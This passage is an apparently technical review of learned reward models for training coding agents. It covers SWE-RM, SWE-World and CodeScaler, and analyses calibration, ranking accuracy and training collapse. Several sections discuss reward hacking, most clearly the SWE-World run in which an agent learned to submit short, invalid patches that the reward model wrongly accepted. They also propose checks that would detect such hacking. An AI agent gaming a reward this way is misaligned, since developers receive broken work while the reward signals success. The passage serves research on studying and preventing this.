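The ratio changed the calibration error more than fourfold but hardly affected AUC or selection, probably because a critic learns how common success is as well as what it looks like. In a 1:8 mixture, 11 percent of the trajectories are correct, while Max solves 67 percent of issues. A critic that always output 0.11 would have a calibration error of 0.56, close to the 0.541 in the table. In the 2:1 mixture, 67 percent of the trajectories are correct, which matches Max's success rate. But this can't fully explain the result, because 2:1 also gave the best calibration on attempts by Flash, whose success rate of 51.6 percent is closer to a 1:1 mixture.

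Verifier B was trained on a 1:4 mixture, a ratio that produced a calibration error of 0.299 in this table. The ratio alone could explain B's calibration error of 0.210. An error caused by the ratio shifts most scores in the same direction and mostly preserves their order, so group-relative advantages would remove much of it.

B's low AUC is harder to explain. On Max's attempts, moving from a 2:1 to a 1:4 ratio lowered AUC by 0.013. Using only Claude's trajectories instead of a mixture lowered it by 0.023, while using only SWE-rebench instead of three datasets combined raised it by 0.008. If these effects added up, they would explain about 0.03 of the 0.095 gap between A and B. Either the factors interact or something else lowered B's AUC.

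The amount of training data also had a large effect. Calibration error was 0.481 with 500 trajectories and 0.067 with 100,000, although it didn't fall steadily (0.158 with 2,000 and 0.232 with 5,000). Critics trained on more than 20,000 trajectories generally selected better as the number of attempts grew. When critics were trained on fewer than 5,000, the success rate could fall with more attempts. Shum and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar trajectories, since a single wrong attempt with a very high score can be selected over correct ones.

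Adding more attempts to a set can only raise its highest proxy score or leave it unchanged. A falling success rate therefore means that the proxy score rose while the true score fell, which is the pattern Gao and colleagues found in text. This is probably the clearest sign of that pattern in the SWE-RM experiments. The evidence comes from real repository patches, but from selection rather than training.

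### Measurements on other agents' attempts

Shum and colleagues measured AUC and calibration on fixed sets of trajectories. The calibration figures for critics A and B come from trajectories generated by Qwen3-Coder-Max. The policy they trained was a smaller Qwen3 model whose trajectories changed with every update, so the figures may not hold for that model.

Later results show how much SWE-RM's gains can depend on the agent. Yao and colleagues used it to choose among eight attempts by each of two models from 2026, working in a different agent framework. Compared with a random choice, SWE-RM raised the success rate from 58.6 to 61.6 percent for Nemotron 3 Ultra and from 64.5 to 67.6 percent for Qwen 3.6 27B. These gains are 17 and 22 percent of the gains a perfect choice would have achieved. They suggest that the new models and framework may have been too different from SWE-RM's training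 data. Shum and colleagues had found gains of 10.4 and 7.6 points, but with 32 attempts, so the results aren't directly comparable.

A shift of this kind might also explain verifier B's collapse. Rad and colleagues derived an equation for random errors that predicts learning whenever the verifier accepts correct outputs more often than wrong ones. Any critic with an AUC above 0.5 does this at some threshold. If B's errors had been random and stayed at their initial rate, training should have been slow but shouldn't have collapsed.

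But *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that this theory, like several others about noisy rewards, assumes that a verifier's errors on different attempts are independent. A critic that overrates some habit violates this assumption whenever several attempts share the habit. Verifier B was trained only on Claude's trajectories, and the policy was a Qwen model. The policy may well have had habits that were absent from B's training data and that B misjudged in the same way each time. This is a guess, but it fits the collapse better than a low AUC alone does.

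Yao and colleagues also report a case where a weak ranking did no visible harm. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on SWE-bench issues, using rewards from a language-model judge that graded the first 40 steps of each attempt against a checklist written for the issue. The judge agreed with the tests on only 60.9 percent of the within-group pairs of attempts whose test results differed. The trained agent still solved 51.6 percent of held-out issues, compared with 49.7 percent after training on full attempts with test-based rewards.

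This reward was better protected than verifier B because the checklists drew on test results from earlier attempts at the same issues, and training skipped groups the judge couldn't separate. Yao and colleagues also chose the final checkpoint using validation issues, which would have hidden a late decline, although validation scores were still rising at the last checkpoint they report. The experiment still makes it doubtful that a ranking accuracy between 60% and 70% is enough to cause a collapse.

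A fairly simple experiment could test whether calibration matters. A researcher could fit a rising curve from verifier B's scores to the observed success rates and replace each score with the matching value on the curve. This would reduce B's calibration error and leave its AUC unchanged. If training with the corrected scores still collapsed, poor calibration would not be the main cause. The opposite test would be to distort verifier A's scores until they were as badly calibrated as B's.

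### Four rewards for one agent

After building SWE-RM, Shum and colleagues compared four rewards in reinforcement learning. All four runs started from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had fine-tuned on agent trajectories. The training issues came from SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, excluding the easiest and hardest. The policy made 16 attempts at each issue, and the runs lasted about 100 steps. The team trained with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips updates for whole attempts instead of single tokens, and used no KL penalty.

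One run used only tests and another only SWE-RM's score. A third used a hybrid reward, where s is SWE-RM's score between 0 and 1:

r = 1 + s if the patch passes the tests

r = s if it fails them

r = s − 0.5 if the agent doesn't finish

With the bonus of 1, the critic can rank passing patches against each other and failing patches against each other, but it can't place a failing patch above a passing one. In the group of four patches from the first section, the critic scored the two correct patches at 0.8 and 0.4 and the two wrong ones at 0.9 and 0.3. The hybrid rewards are 1.8 and 1.4 for the correct patches and 0.9 and 0.3 for the wrong ones. The advantages become +1.25 and +0.53 for the correct patches and −0.36 and −1.43 for the wrong ones, whereas the critic alone had reinforced a wrong patch most. The bonus can't prevent this in a group where every attempt fails.

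The scale of the critic's scores does matter in this formula. Multiplying them all by 0.1 would leave the tests almost entirely in control.

The fourth run used a critic that the paper calls poorly calibrated. This critic was trained on 5,000 of Claude's trajectories from SWE-rebench, with a 1:2 label ratio, and is separate from verifier B. SWE-RM was trained on about twenty times as many trajectories, and they were more varied.

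On SWE-bench Verified, the hybrid run reached 54.8 percent and the tests-only run reached 51.8 percent. The critic-only run improved quickly at first but finished weaker. Shum and colleagues also tested the agents on issues from newer repositories (SWE-bench Live), two benchmarks in other programming languages, and command-line tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Benchmark | Hybrid | Tests only | SWE-RM only | Poorly calibrated critic |
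|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Live (Lite) | 22.4 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 12.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 35.7 | 33.3 | 33.0 | 21.0 |
| Multi-SWE-bench Mini | 20.0 | 18.5 | 18.8 | 10.0 |
| Terminal Bench | 32.5 | 30.0 | 31.3 | 15.0 |

The agent trained with the poorly calibrated critic finished 8 to 15 points behind the agent trained on tests. The table doesn't include the agent's scores before training, so we can't tell whether this critic made the agent worse or only failed to improve it. We also can't tell whether poor calibration was the cause. The critic had so little training data that it probably had other faults too, and "undertrained" would be a fairer name for it.

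Encouragingly, an agent in SWE-RM that never received test results as a reward did about as well on all four benchmarks as one that did. Tests still played a part, because they were used to label the critic's training data.

### How solid the three-point gain is

The hybrid reward's lead over tests is small enough to need checking against ordinary variation between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran several coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified without changing anything between runs. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and its settings. Shum and colleagues gave their agents one attempt per issue and always took the most likely token, but Bjarnason and colleagues measured standard deviations above 1.5 points even with this way of choosing tokens.

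If each result has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two results has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a 3-point lead is only 1.4 standard deviations. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports, from a power analysis on this benchmark, that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs and detecting a 1-point gain about 36. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so a 3-point gain would take about four.

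The hybrid agent led on all the other benchmarks, scoring 1.5 to 2.5 points higher than the agent trained on tests, which makes chance a less likely explanation. However, these benchmarks all measure the same two trained agents, and the paper reports one result for each reward. The scores therefore provide little evidence of how much the result would change if the team repeated the training with new random seeds.

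Some of the hybrid reward's advantage may also come from flaws in the tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited tasks from SWE-Gym, one of the two sources of training issues here, and found that 55 percent of the tasks it judged had a test that rejects correct fixes. Agents trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two held-out benchmarks than agents trained on the originals. Filtering tasks by how often agents pass them did not produce a similar gain, so Shum and colleagues' difficulty filter probably left many of these flaws in place.

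Those gains are about as large as the hybrid reward's, although the models and benchmarks may not be comparable. A critic can reduce the effect of a bad test by scoring a correct fix that the test rejects above an incorrect patch, unless it learned the same error from its test-based labels. A run that used only audited tests would show how much of the 3 points a developer could get by repairing the tests instead of adding a critic.

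### The critic-only run's weaker finish

Shum and colleagues think errors in SWE-RM's scores probably caused the critic-only run's weaker finish. That is plausible, but it isn't evidence of overoptimization, because the run they describe settled at a lower level rather than declining.

A critic can hold an agent back without causing any decline, as in the earlier calculation where false positives kept correctness from rising above 80 percent. Chance is another possible explanation. On each of the four other benchmarks, the critic-only agent scored within 1.3 points of the agent trained on tests, and it was ahead on three. Differences of that size are well within the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. The critic-only agent trailed the hybrid agent on all four, by 1.2 to 2.7 points, which suggests that tests added something, but one run per reward isn't enough to confirm it.

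The SWE-RM runs may also have been too short for overoptimization to appear. In the previous section's experiments with planted biases, four of the six cases of reward hacking began only after step 100, about where the SWE-RM runs ended. SWE-RM's respectable result is therefore weak evidence of what an agent would learn from it over a thousand steps.

Verifier B's collapse is a much stronger candidate for overoptimization. For that run, Shum and colleagues plot the agent's success rate but not the average score B gave it. If that score rose while the success rate fell, it would mean that the agent had learned to exploit B and that a better or more recent critic might have helped, whereas a drop in both would point to unstable updates.

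## SWE-World, where a predicted test report was exploited

Verifier B's training run collapsed, but Shum and colleagues don't describe what the agent was doing by the end. *SWE-World* (Sun and colleagues, February 2026) describes the agent's behaviour in another collapse on repository issues. The agent's reward came from a model that predicted test outcomes. The agent improved with one version of that model, but with a less accurate version its attempts became drastically shorter. Sun and colleagues concluded that it had learned to submit short, invalid solutions that the model wrongly accepted.

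### Training without running the repository

In SWE-World, three components replace the containers in which agents normally work. A sandbox holds the repository's files and actually carries out the agent's operations on them. When the agent runs code, a language model predicts what the command would print and whether it would end in an error. When the agent submits a patch, a reward model writes a predicted test report and then a verdict, which is 1 if the model predicts that every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test would pass, and 0 otherwise.

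To reject the invoice patch in the earlier example, the reward model would have to work out by reading alone that a test expecting $110 gets $100. It has far more to read than an ordinary patch critic, including the tests, the reference patch, and a short analysis of the bug that another model wrote from both. The Dockerless critic's performance suggests how much a reference patch can help. Zeng and colleagues found that it had an AUC of 0.783 even without exploring the repository, only slightly below its full score and well above those of the earlier trained critics. Differences in training probably explain part of that lead.

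SWE-World removes the need to run tests, but somebody still has to write them. Sun and colleagues collected 16,550 issues from 3,763 repositories without building any environments, and fine-tuned their agents on those issues. The method is less helpful for private code that has no tests.

To train the reward model, Sun and colleagues ran agents in real containers, recorded the test results, and kept equal numbers of passes and failures. To teach the model to reason before predicting a result, they gave a larger Qwen3 model each true result and had it write reasoning that led to that result, as if it were making a prediction. Another model filtered out reasoning that revealed the answer. They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 21,000 of these examples.

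### How often the verdict is wrong

The 32-billion-parameter reward model's verdicts matched the real test results on 75.4 percent of attempts at SWE-bench Verified. Its precision was 0.779, so about 22 percent of the patches it accepted were wrong. Its recall was 0.770, which means it accepted 77 percent of the correct patches.

The three figures also reveal how many wrong patches it let through. Let s be the share of test attempts that were correct:

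correct but rejected = 0.230s

wrong but accepted = 0.770s × 0.221 / 0.779 = 0.218s

total errors = 0.448s = 1 − 0.754, so s = 0.55

The other 45 percent of attempts were wrong patches, and the model accepted about 27 percent of them. Rad and colleagues' J, the gap between the model's acceptance rates for correct and wrong patches, was therefore about 0.50.

Using a larger model barely improved accuracy. The 72-billion-parameter version reached 0.770, and GLM-4.7, a general-purpose model that Sun and colleagues only prompted, reached 0.768. These models misjudged almost a quarter of the patches even though they were given the tests and the accepted fix.

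In *SWE-Master*, a companion project by many of the same researchers, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a SWE-World reward model on another agent's attempts. The accuracy and precision figures in the paper's text are swapped in its table. The table's figures (accuracy 0.716, precision 0.776, recall 0.714) imply that 58 percent of the attempts were correct, which fits the agent's measured success rate. The text's figures imply 39 percent, so the table is probably right. The table's figures give a J of about 0.43, slightly worse than on Sun and colleagues' own test set.

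Precision was probably even lower on the training issues. Under real tests, the SWE-Master agent began reinforcement learning with an average reward of 0.35. If 35 percent of an agent's patches are correct and the reward model's error rates stay the same, 39 percent of the patches the reward model accepts are wrong.

Written reasoning reduced these errors substantially. With 4,000 training examples each, a model that reasoned before producing the report and verdict had an accuracy of 0.712, compared with 0.578 for one that did not. If the test set had equal numbers of correct and wrong patches, accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, which gives a J of roughly 0.42 with reasoning and 0.16 without. If it was instead the test set with 55 percent correct attempts, accepting every patch would have scored 0.55, almost as well as the model without reasoning.

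The same change helped the model that predicts command output only slightly. An agent working with its predictions solved 56.0 percent of issues when that model reasoned first and 55.2 percent when it didn't. Sun and colleagues suggest that an agent can recover from slightly wrong output by investigating further, whereas misjudging one test can flip the reward.

### The run that improved and the run that collapsed

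The main run started from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model that Sun and colleagues had fine-tuned on agent trajectories. Each update used 32 issues with four attempts at each. An attempt's advantage was its reward minus the average reward of the other three. The objective had no KL penalty. Attempts that ran out of time, turns or tokens before submitting received half the usual reward.

With the reasoning reward model, the average reward rose steadily and the number of turns per attempt fell gradually. When Sun and colleagues ran real tests on the trained agent's patches, its success rate on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 52.0 to 55.0 percent, a gain of 15 issues out of 500. Bjarnason and colleagues' repeated evaluations suggest that chance could produce a gain that size. But a 4-billion-parameter agent also improved, from 25.6 to 30.0 percent, which makes a real gain more likely.

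The comparison run used a reward model without reasoning. The agent's trajectory length collapsed after step 20, when it had made about 2,560 attempts. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking and attribute it to the reward model's low precision.

SWE-World reports no real test results for this run. The researchers based their diagnosis on the predicted reward, the number of turns and their own reading of what the agent was submitting. Their account is credible because they could inspect the patches, but it doesn't establish when the agent's true success rate began to fall or how far it fell. The plotted lengths are also measured in turns rather than lines of code, so they don't show how long the patches were. For example, an agent can spend 80 turns finding a one-line fix.

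The accuracy of the reward model in the failed run is also uncertain. Sun and colleagues prepared 21,000 examples without reasoning but list training settings only for the version with reasoning. The 0.578 figure comes from the smaller comparison, and a model trained on more examples may have been more accurate.

### Why short attempts can win

When a reward model barely distinguishes correct patches from wrong ones, careful work earns little more reward than careless work. Even a small penalty for working longer, such as giving unfinished attempts half the reward, can then outweigh the benefit.

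Song and colleagues report that early in their training with real tests, about 20 percent of attempts ran out of budget, often because the agent kept writing and revising tests instead of submitting. About 24 percent of those unfinished attempts already contained a correct patch.

Suppose 80 percent of long attempts end in a submission, and 40 percent of those are correct. The other 20 percent run out of budget, and 25 percent of those are correct. Short attempts always end in a submission, but only 5 percent are correct. The table gives the average reward for each kind of attempt, and for long attempts if the agent learned to submit them all in time.

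| Scorer | Long attempts | Long attempts, all submitted | Short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tests | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Accepts 77% of correct and 27% of wrong patches | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Accepts 70% of correct and 55% of wrong patches | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

Under real tests, long attempts receive about seven times as much reward as short ones. With the weakest scorer, short attempts receive slightly more, although the scorer is not biased toward them. Rad and colleagues' theory does not include this cause of collapse. In their theory, the reward depends only on correctness, and random errors only slow learning. By their estimate, a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training time. A J of 0.16 would multiply it by about six.

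The half reward probably isn't the whole explanation, because the agent could earn more reward by submitting its long attempts in time. A bias towards short patches would remove that advantage. If the weakest scorer accepted 65 percent of wrong short patches instead of 55 percent, short attempts would earn 0.65, more than any long attempt in the table.

Such a bias has a plausible cause. A patch that changes almost nothing breaks almost nothing, so it passes nearly all the pass-to-pass tests. A predicted report on it can be right about dozens of tests and wrong only about the fail-to-pass test that matters. A long patch contains more code that the reward model could flag as faulty. Sun and colleagues don't test this explanation, though they could have by comparing the reward model's error rates on short and long patches.

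A weak reward model also keeps training the agent on issues the agent can't solve. If all four attempts at an issue are wrong, a scorer that accepts each wrong patch with probability 0.55 will accept some and reject others in 87 percent of such groups. For the scorer that accepts 27 percent of wrong patches, the figure is 71 percent. If the errors are random, these updates largely cancel out over time. If the scorer accepts short patches more often, the updates consistently favor short patches, and there is no correct patch in the group to offset this effect.

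### Other explanations for the collapse

Training for long-running agents can collapse even when the reward isn't learned. In one of their experiments, Song and colleagues used real tests to determine the reward. They gave unfinished attempts no reward and left them out of the update, a method that had worked for another team, but the average reward fell continuously until training collapsed. They fixed the problem by scoring whatever patch the agent had produced when its budget ran out and giving half the reward if it was correct.

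SWE-World's training recipe includes the same half-reward rule, so this cause is unlikely there. The two collapses should also look different, because under exploitation the predicted reward stays high while real quality falls, whereas in the SWE-Master experiment the reward itself declined.

Noise in the updates is harder to rule out. Rad and colleagues show that random fluctuations in training shrink with the square root of the group size, so groups of four fluctuate twice as much as the groups of 16 that Shum and colleagues used. With a J near 0.16, there is little signal to counteract them. An agent needs dozens of sensible steps to finish a long attempt, and random damage to the policy could make it give up sooner. Sun and colleagues report only one failed run, so it is unclear whether a repeat would fail in the same way.

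The predicted command output may also have encouraged shorter attempts, since checking a patch is less worthwhile if the result may be wrong. When Sun and colleagues gave an existing agent predicted output from their 32-billion-parameter model instead of real output, its success rate fell from 68.4 to 55.2 percent. Both of their training runs used the same output model, so errors in its predictions can't explain why only one run collapsed. They might explain why attempts became slightly shorter even in the successful run. The SWE-Master agent, trained with nearly the same recipe but with real containers and tests, took more turns as it improved. Sun and colleagues attribute the slightly shorter attempts to efficiency, which is also possible.

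A weak critic doesn't always lead to collapse. Zeng and colleagues trained one agent with three rewards. The table gives the resulting success rates in percent on SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks, one in several programming languages and one with harder issues.

| Reward | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| DeepSWE Verifier | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |
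| Dockerless critic | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| Real tests | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

Training with the DeepSWE Verifier, which had an AUC of 0.667, did not measurably improve the agent and may have made it slightly worse. One would expect this from a weak reward whose errors the agent hasn't learned to exploit. The contrast with SWE-World's failed run supports the idea that the kind of error matters as well as the number, although the agents and training settings also differed.

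Exploitation seems the most likely explanation of the SWE-World collapse. Sun and colleagues saw a different result when they changed the reward model, and a weak reward model would plausibly reward the behaviour they describe. Real test results at a few checkpoints would have confirmed this or ruled it out.

### Checks that could have caught it

The number of turns was a useful warning sign in this case, and it is easy to record. But it fell in both runs, so a developer can't tell from it alone whether an agent has become efficient or has stopped trying. A developer should also track the size of the patches, the share that change no working code, and the share that touch none of the files in the reference patch. The last figure needs care, because a correct fix can sometimes go in a different file.

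Running real tests on a small sample of accepted patches would have been more conclusive. It was feasible, because all three datasets that Sun and colleagues used for reinforcement learning come with containers. If 22 percent of accepted patches are wrong, a random sample of 100 estimates that rate with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so repeated samples would clearly show a rise to 50 percent. The developer would need to sample at regular intervals, because this agent's behaviour changed within a few dozen updates.

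Before training starts, a developer could test the reward model without containers by submitting, for each training issue, patches that are empty or add only a comment. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code by definition, so the correct verdict for these patches is always 0. Any patch the model accepts is a false positive, and a high acceptance rate would be a reason not to train with that model.

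A broader audit before training can show which tasks will give undeserved rewards. For short programs, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes sampling 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counting those that passed weak tests but failed stronger ones. The counts closely predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But the false positives in that study didn't spread during training. An audit of the starting agent's patches could easily miss a habit that starts rare and spreads later, so it can't replace checks during the run.

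### Training on the verdicts or selecting with them

Sun and colleagues also used the reasoning reward model for best-of-n selection. The trained agent made eight attempts at each issue, the reward model judged each attempt three times, and the attempt with the highest average score became the answer. This raised the success rate from 55.0 to 68.2 percent, a gain of 13.2 points, compared with 3.0 points from training with the same reward model. However, selection requires eight attempts at every issue, while the gain from training requires no extra attempts.

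A developer couldn't reproduce the 68.2 percent on a new issue, because the reward model still reads the tests and the reference patch when it selects an attempt, and an unsolved issue has no reference patch. Two earlier critics without this information reached 59.4 and 59.6 percent on the same attempts. Sun and colleagues attribute their model's lead to its predicted test reports, but access to the reference patch could account for much of it.

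This objection applies less to training, where developers normally use solved issues and already have the reference patches. After training, the agent has to work without them, so its 55.0 percent is a fair measure of what it learned.

The gains from training and selection also overlap. Song and colleagues trained the SWE-Master agent with real tests, which raised its single-attempt success rate from 57.8 to 61.4 percent, a gain of 3.6 points. When a SWE-World reward model chose among eight attempts, training raised the rate by only 0.6 points, from 70.2 to 70.8 percent. Training seems mainly to have made the agent more likely to find a fix on its first attempt that it could already find in eight.

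## CodeScaler, where three reward models train the same programmer

Running tests takes far fewer resources on programming-contest problems than on repositories, because each answer is a single program that reads an input and prints an output. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used contest problems, and no repository patches, to train the same language model against three reward models and against tests. One reward model, also called CodeScaler, improved the language model slightly more than tests did, and the other two did much worse. On a larger set of problems, training collapsed with one of the weaker two and made the language model steadily worse with the other.

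### AceCoder's mixed results

One of the weaker reward models, AceCodeRM, comes from *AceCoder* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an early project to train code reward models on synthesized tests. GPT-4o-mini rewrote existing coding questions and proposed about 20 tests for each. A stronger coding model then wrote a program for each question, and the team deleted every test that its program failed. This left 87,149 questions with about 16 tests each. The filter removes many bad tests but keeps a wrong one if the stronger model made the same mistake.

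The team then sampled 16 programs per question and trained AceCodeRM on pairs of better and worse programs. The reward model gives each program a score r, which can be any number, and training fits the probability that one program is better than another:

P(A better than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

A pair qualified only if the better program passed more than 80 percent of the tests, the worse one passed at least one test, and their pass rates differed by more than 40 percentage points. Among programs with pass rates of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the only valid pair is 0.9 and 0.3. The team left out programs that passed nothing because the cause was often a small syntax error or a missing package. AceCodeRM was therefore not trained on programs that fail every test, which a policy may write often early in training.

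Zeng, Jiang and colleagues trained three 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with rewards from AceCodeRM and, separately, with a reward of 1 for passing every test. The table gives average benchmark scores.

| Starting model | Before training | AceCodeRM as reward | Tests as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, instruction-tuned | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Coder, base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |
| Coder, instruction-tuned | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |

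Training against AceCodeRM beat training against tests once, by 0.6 points, and did worse twice. The gap was largest for the base model, whose average score doesn't show that it got worse on one benchmark. On HumanEval, which tests short functions, AceCodeRM raised the base model's score from 61.6 to 83.5, nearly as much as tests did. But on the code-completion version of BigCodeBench, which has more practical tasks, the score fell from 45.8 to 41.9, while tests raised it to 48.6. The team suspected reward hacking. They may be right, but the paper doesn't show how AceCodeRM's score changed during training, and a reward model that works only for simple functions could produce the same pattern.

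### Four rewards for Qwen3-8B-Base

Zhu and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which has no instruction tuning, and trained it with GRPO on DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 contest problems with verified tests. The policy wrote eight programs per problem, and the runs lasted 250 steps. The three reward models were AceCodeRM, CodeScaler, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose reward model. The table gives the percentage of correct programs on four benchmarks.

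| Reward | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | MBPP | CodeForces | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.75 | 19.03 | 61.70 | 5.35 | 24.96 |
| Skywork | 18.50 | 23.22 | 67.59 | 8.00 | 29.33 |
| AceCodeRM | 22.75 | 28.34 | 71.94 | 9.74 | 33.19 |
| Tests | 23.60 | 32.00 | 76.01 | 16.43 | 37.01 |
| CodeScaler | 24.80 | 33.94 | 75.90 | 19.61 | 38.56 |

The policy finished with higher scores than it started with under all three reward models. The gains from the weaker two were smaller than those from tests, particularly on the hard CodeForces problems.

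CodeScaler's lead over test rewards is only 1.55 points, but it also led when Zhu and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter policy and two other problem sets. Across all six combinations of policy and problem set, with a fifth benchmark included, it led by 0.8 to 2.1 points. Zhu and colleagues attribute this lead to CodeScaler's continuous scores. It may also have led because it learned from an earlier 250-step run with test rewards on the same DeepCoder problems, so the policy it trained benefited indirectly from more test results than the policy trained on tests for 250 steps. A longer test-rewarded run would have been a fairer comparison.

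The other two problem sets have synthetic tests, which can be weak. One problem asks for the number of ways to plant a flowerbed, for any n from 3 to 30, but its tests stop at n = 9. A program that tries the arrangements one branch at a time follows about 33,000 branches at n = 9 and passes, but at n = 30 it would have to follow about 10^17 and would be far too slow. Tests like these give full reward to a program that a good critic might reject. But CodeScaler's lead was no larger on the synthetic sets than on DeepCoder, so weak tests can't be the main reason for it.

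### Collapse, decline and steady improvement

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write 20,000 new problems without tests and added them to DeepCoder's 24,000. Training with CodeScaler stayed stable on the combined set and raised the policy's CodeForces score to 22.18, compared with 19.61 on the smaller set. Training with Skywork collapsed, with responses quickly growing much longer while the reward fell rapidly. With AceCodeRM, the policy's performance declined throughout training, though the run did not collapse.

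The collapse of the Skywork run doesn't fit the definition of overoptimization, because the proxy score fell. It was instability, though exploitation might have started it. If Skywork overrated long answers, the policy would have kept lengthening them until many hit the 16,384-token limit and broke off before the program was complete. The reward would then have risen with length at first and fallen later, but Zhu and colleagues describe only the fall.

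AceCodeRM's run is the better candidate for overoptimization. The true score fell, as the definition requires, and training continued without collapsing, so the optimizer was probably still raising AceCodeRM's score. Zhu and colleagues don't report that score, though, so overoptimization is likely but not established.

Zhu and colleagues extended CodeScaler's DeepCoder run to 650 steps, more than six times the length of the SWE-RM runs, and measured the policy every 50 steps. CodeScaler's score and the share of correct programs both rose steadily. This is good evidence that a learned reward can stay reliable during long training, although the policy was trained on the same problems as CodeScaler.

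Zhu and colleagues' standard settings include a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005. They say the penalty helped stabilize training with reward models, but they give no comparison without it. If the Skywork run also used these settings, the penalty wasn't enough to prevent its collapse.

### How CodeScaler is protected

CodeScaler is a copy of the Skywork model trained further on code. To collect the training data, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 250 steps with test rewards and kept the programs it wrote after the first 100 steps. They paired programs that passed every test with programs for the same problem that failed at least one, which gave 52,574 pairs. The failures came from a policy that was already improving, so they resemble the mistakes a later policy is likely to make. When that later policy is also Qwen3-8B-Base, CodeScaler has already been trained on programs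 from a run similar to the one it will score.

They then added pairs in which the worse program solves a different problem. Without such pairs, a policy might learn to submit polished but irrelevant code. On held-out examples, the added pairs lowered CodeScaler's average score for mismatched programs from −6.87 to −14.85.

The remaining protections apply during reinforcement learning. Before CodeScaler scores a response, a program extracts the code and rejects the response unless it contains exactly one code block. The program then tries to build the code's abstract syntax tree, the structure Python builds from a program before running it. This check catches an unclosed bracket but not a misspelt variable name, which causes an error only when the line runs.

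Rejected responses need a reward lower than any valid program's. Setting it to 0 isn't enough by itself, because the reward model's scores can be negative. At the start of training, 32 percent of the policy's programs had negative scores, so broken code with a reward of 0 would have outranked them. Zhu and colleagues therefore convert the score z of a valid program to

reward = ln(1 + e^z)

and give invalid code 0. The formula is always positive. It barely changes large scores (10 stays at about 10) and squeezes negative ones towards zero (−3 becomes 0.05). In this invented group, the policy has written one good program, two poor ones and one that doesn't parse.

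| Program | Score z | Advantage with raw scores | Converted reward | Advantage with converted rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | +1.39 | 2.13 | +1.72 |
| Poor | −1 | −0.28 | 0.31 | −0.35 |
| Very poor | −3 | −1.39 | 0.05 | −0.65 |
| Doesn't parse | set to 0 | +0.28 | 0 | −0.71 |

With raw scores, the update reinforces the program that doesn't parse, but after the conversion that program has the lowest advantage. This protection is narrow because any nonsense that parses still gets a reward slightly above zero, and training depends on the reward model to score it below better programs.

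### How much the checks contributed

The earlier comparison used these checks with CodeScaler but not with Skywork, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model. Zhu and colleagues also trained the policy against Skywork with the checks added.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | MBPP | CodeForces | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 18.50 | 23.22 | 67.59 | 8.00 | 29.33 |
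| Skywork with checks | 20.74 | 27.45 | 69.79 | 10.00 | 32.00 |
| CodeScaler with checks | 24.80 | 33.94 | 75.90 | 19.61 | 38.56 |

The checks added 2.7 points, and the better reward model added another 6.6. Because CodeScaler is a retrained Skywork of the same size, the second gain must come from the additional training data. On CodeForces, the additional data added almost five times as much as the checks.

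No run used CodeScaler without the checks. Since CodeScaler learned from failed programs, it may already give broken code low scores, in which case the checks would add less than they did for Skywork. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the syntax check from that of the converted reward. There were many invalid responses for the checks to catch early in training, when they peaked at 30 to 37 percent of the policy's responses. About 7 percent were still invalid by step 250.

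The quality of the test labels mattered too. Zhu and colleagues built another version of the reward model from a run on KodCode, one of the sets with synthetic tests. They then used each version to train a policy on a third problem set. The policy trained with the KodCode version scored 11.58 on CodeForces, compared with 15.95 for the one trained with the original.

CodeScaler also tested looser labels that counted a program as good if it passed more than 70 percent of the tests, much as AceCoder had. The average after reinforcement learning was 37.94 with the looser labels and 38.56 with the strict ones, and the paper concludes that strict labels are better. But the looser labels did better on CodeContests and CodeForces, and their lower average comes mainly from MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks. AceCoder's looser labels therefore don't convincingly explain AceCodeRM's weaker results.

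### Selection and training rank them differently

The next table compares how well the reward models choose the best of eight programs and train the policy. Its last column comes from *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026), an independent benchmark that tests how well reward models pick the more correct of two pieces of code.

| Reward model | Best-of-8 selection | After training the policy | Accuracy on Themis pairs |
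|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8B | 41.17 | 29.33 | 87.25 |
| AceCodeRM, 7B | 40.48 | 33.19 | 82.48 |
| CodeScaler, 1.7B | 38.16 | 35.40 | – |
| CodeScaler, 4B | 39.82 | 37.20 | 85.58 |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 44.15 | 38.56 | 87.42 |

Skywork is slightly better than AceCodeRM at selection but almost four points worse as a training reward. Even with the checks added, the policy trained with Skywork scores 32.00, below the 33.19 for AceCodeRM. The smallest CodeScaler is the worst of the five at selection but trains a better policy than either Skywork or AceCodeRM, though its run presumably had the checks. As with SWE-RM's verifiers A and B, selection results are a poor predictor of how well these models work as training rewards.

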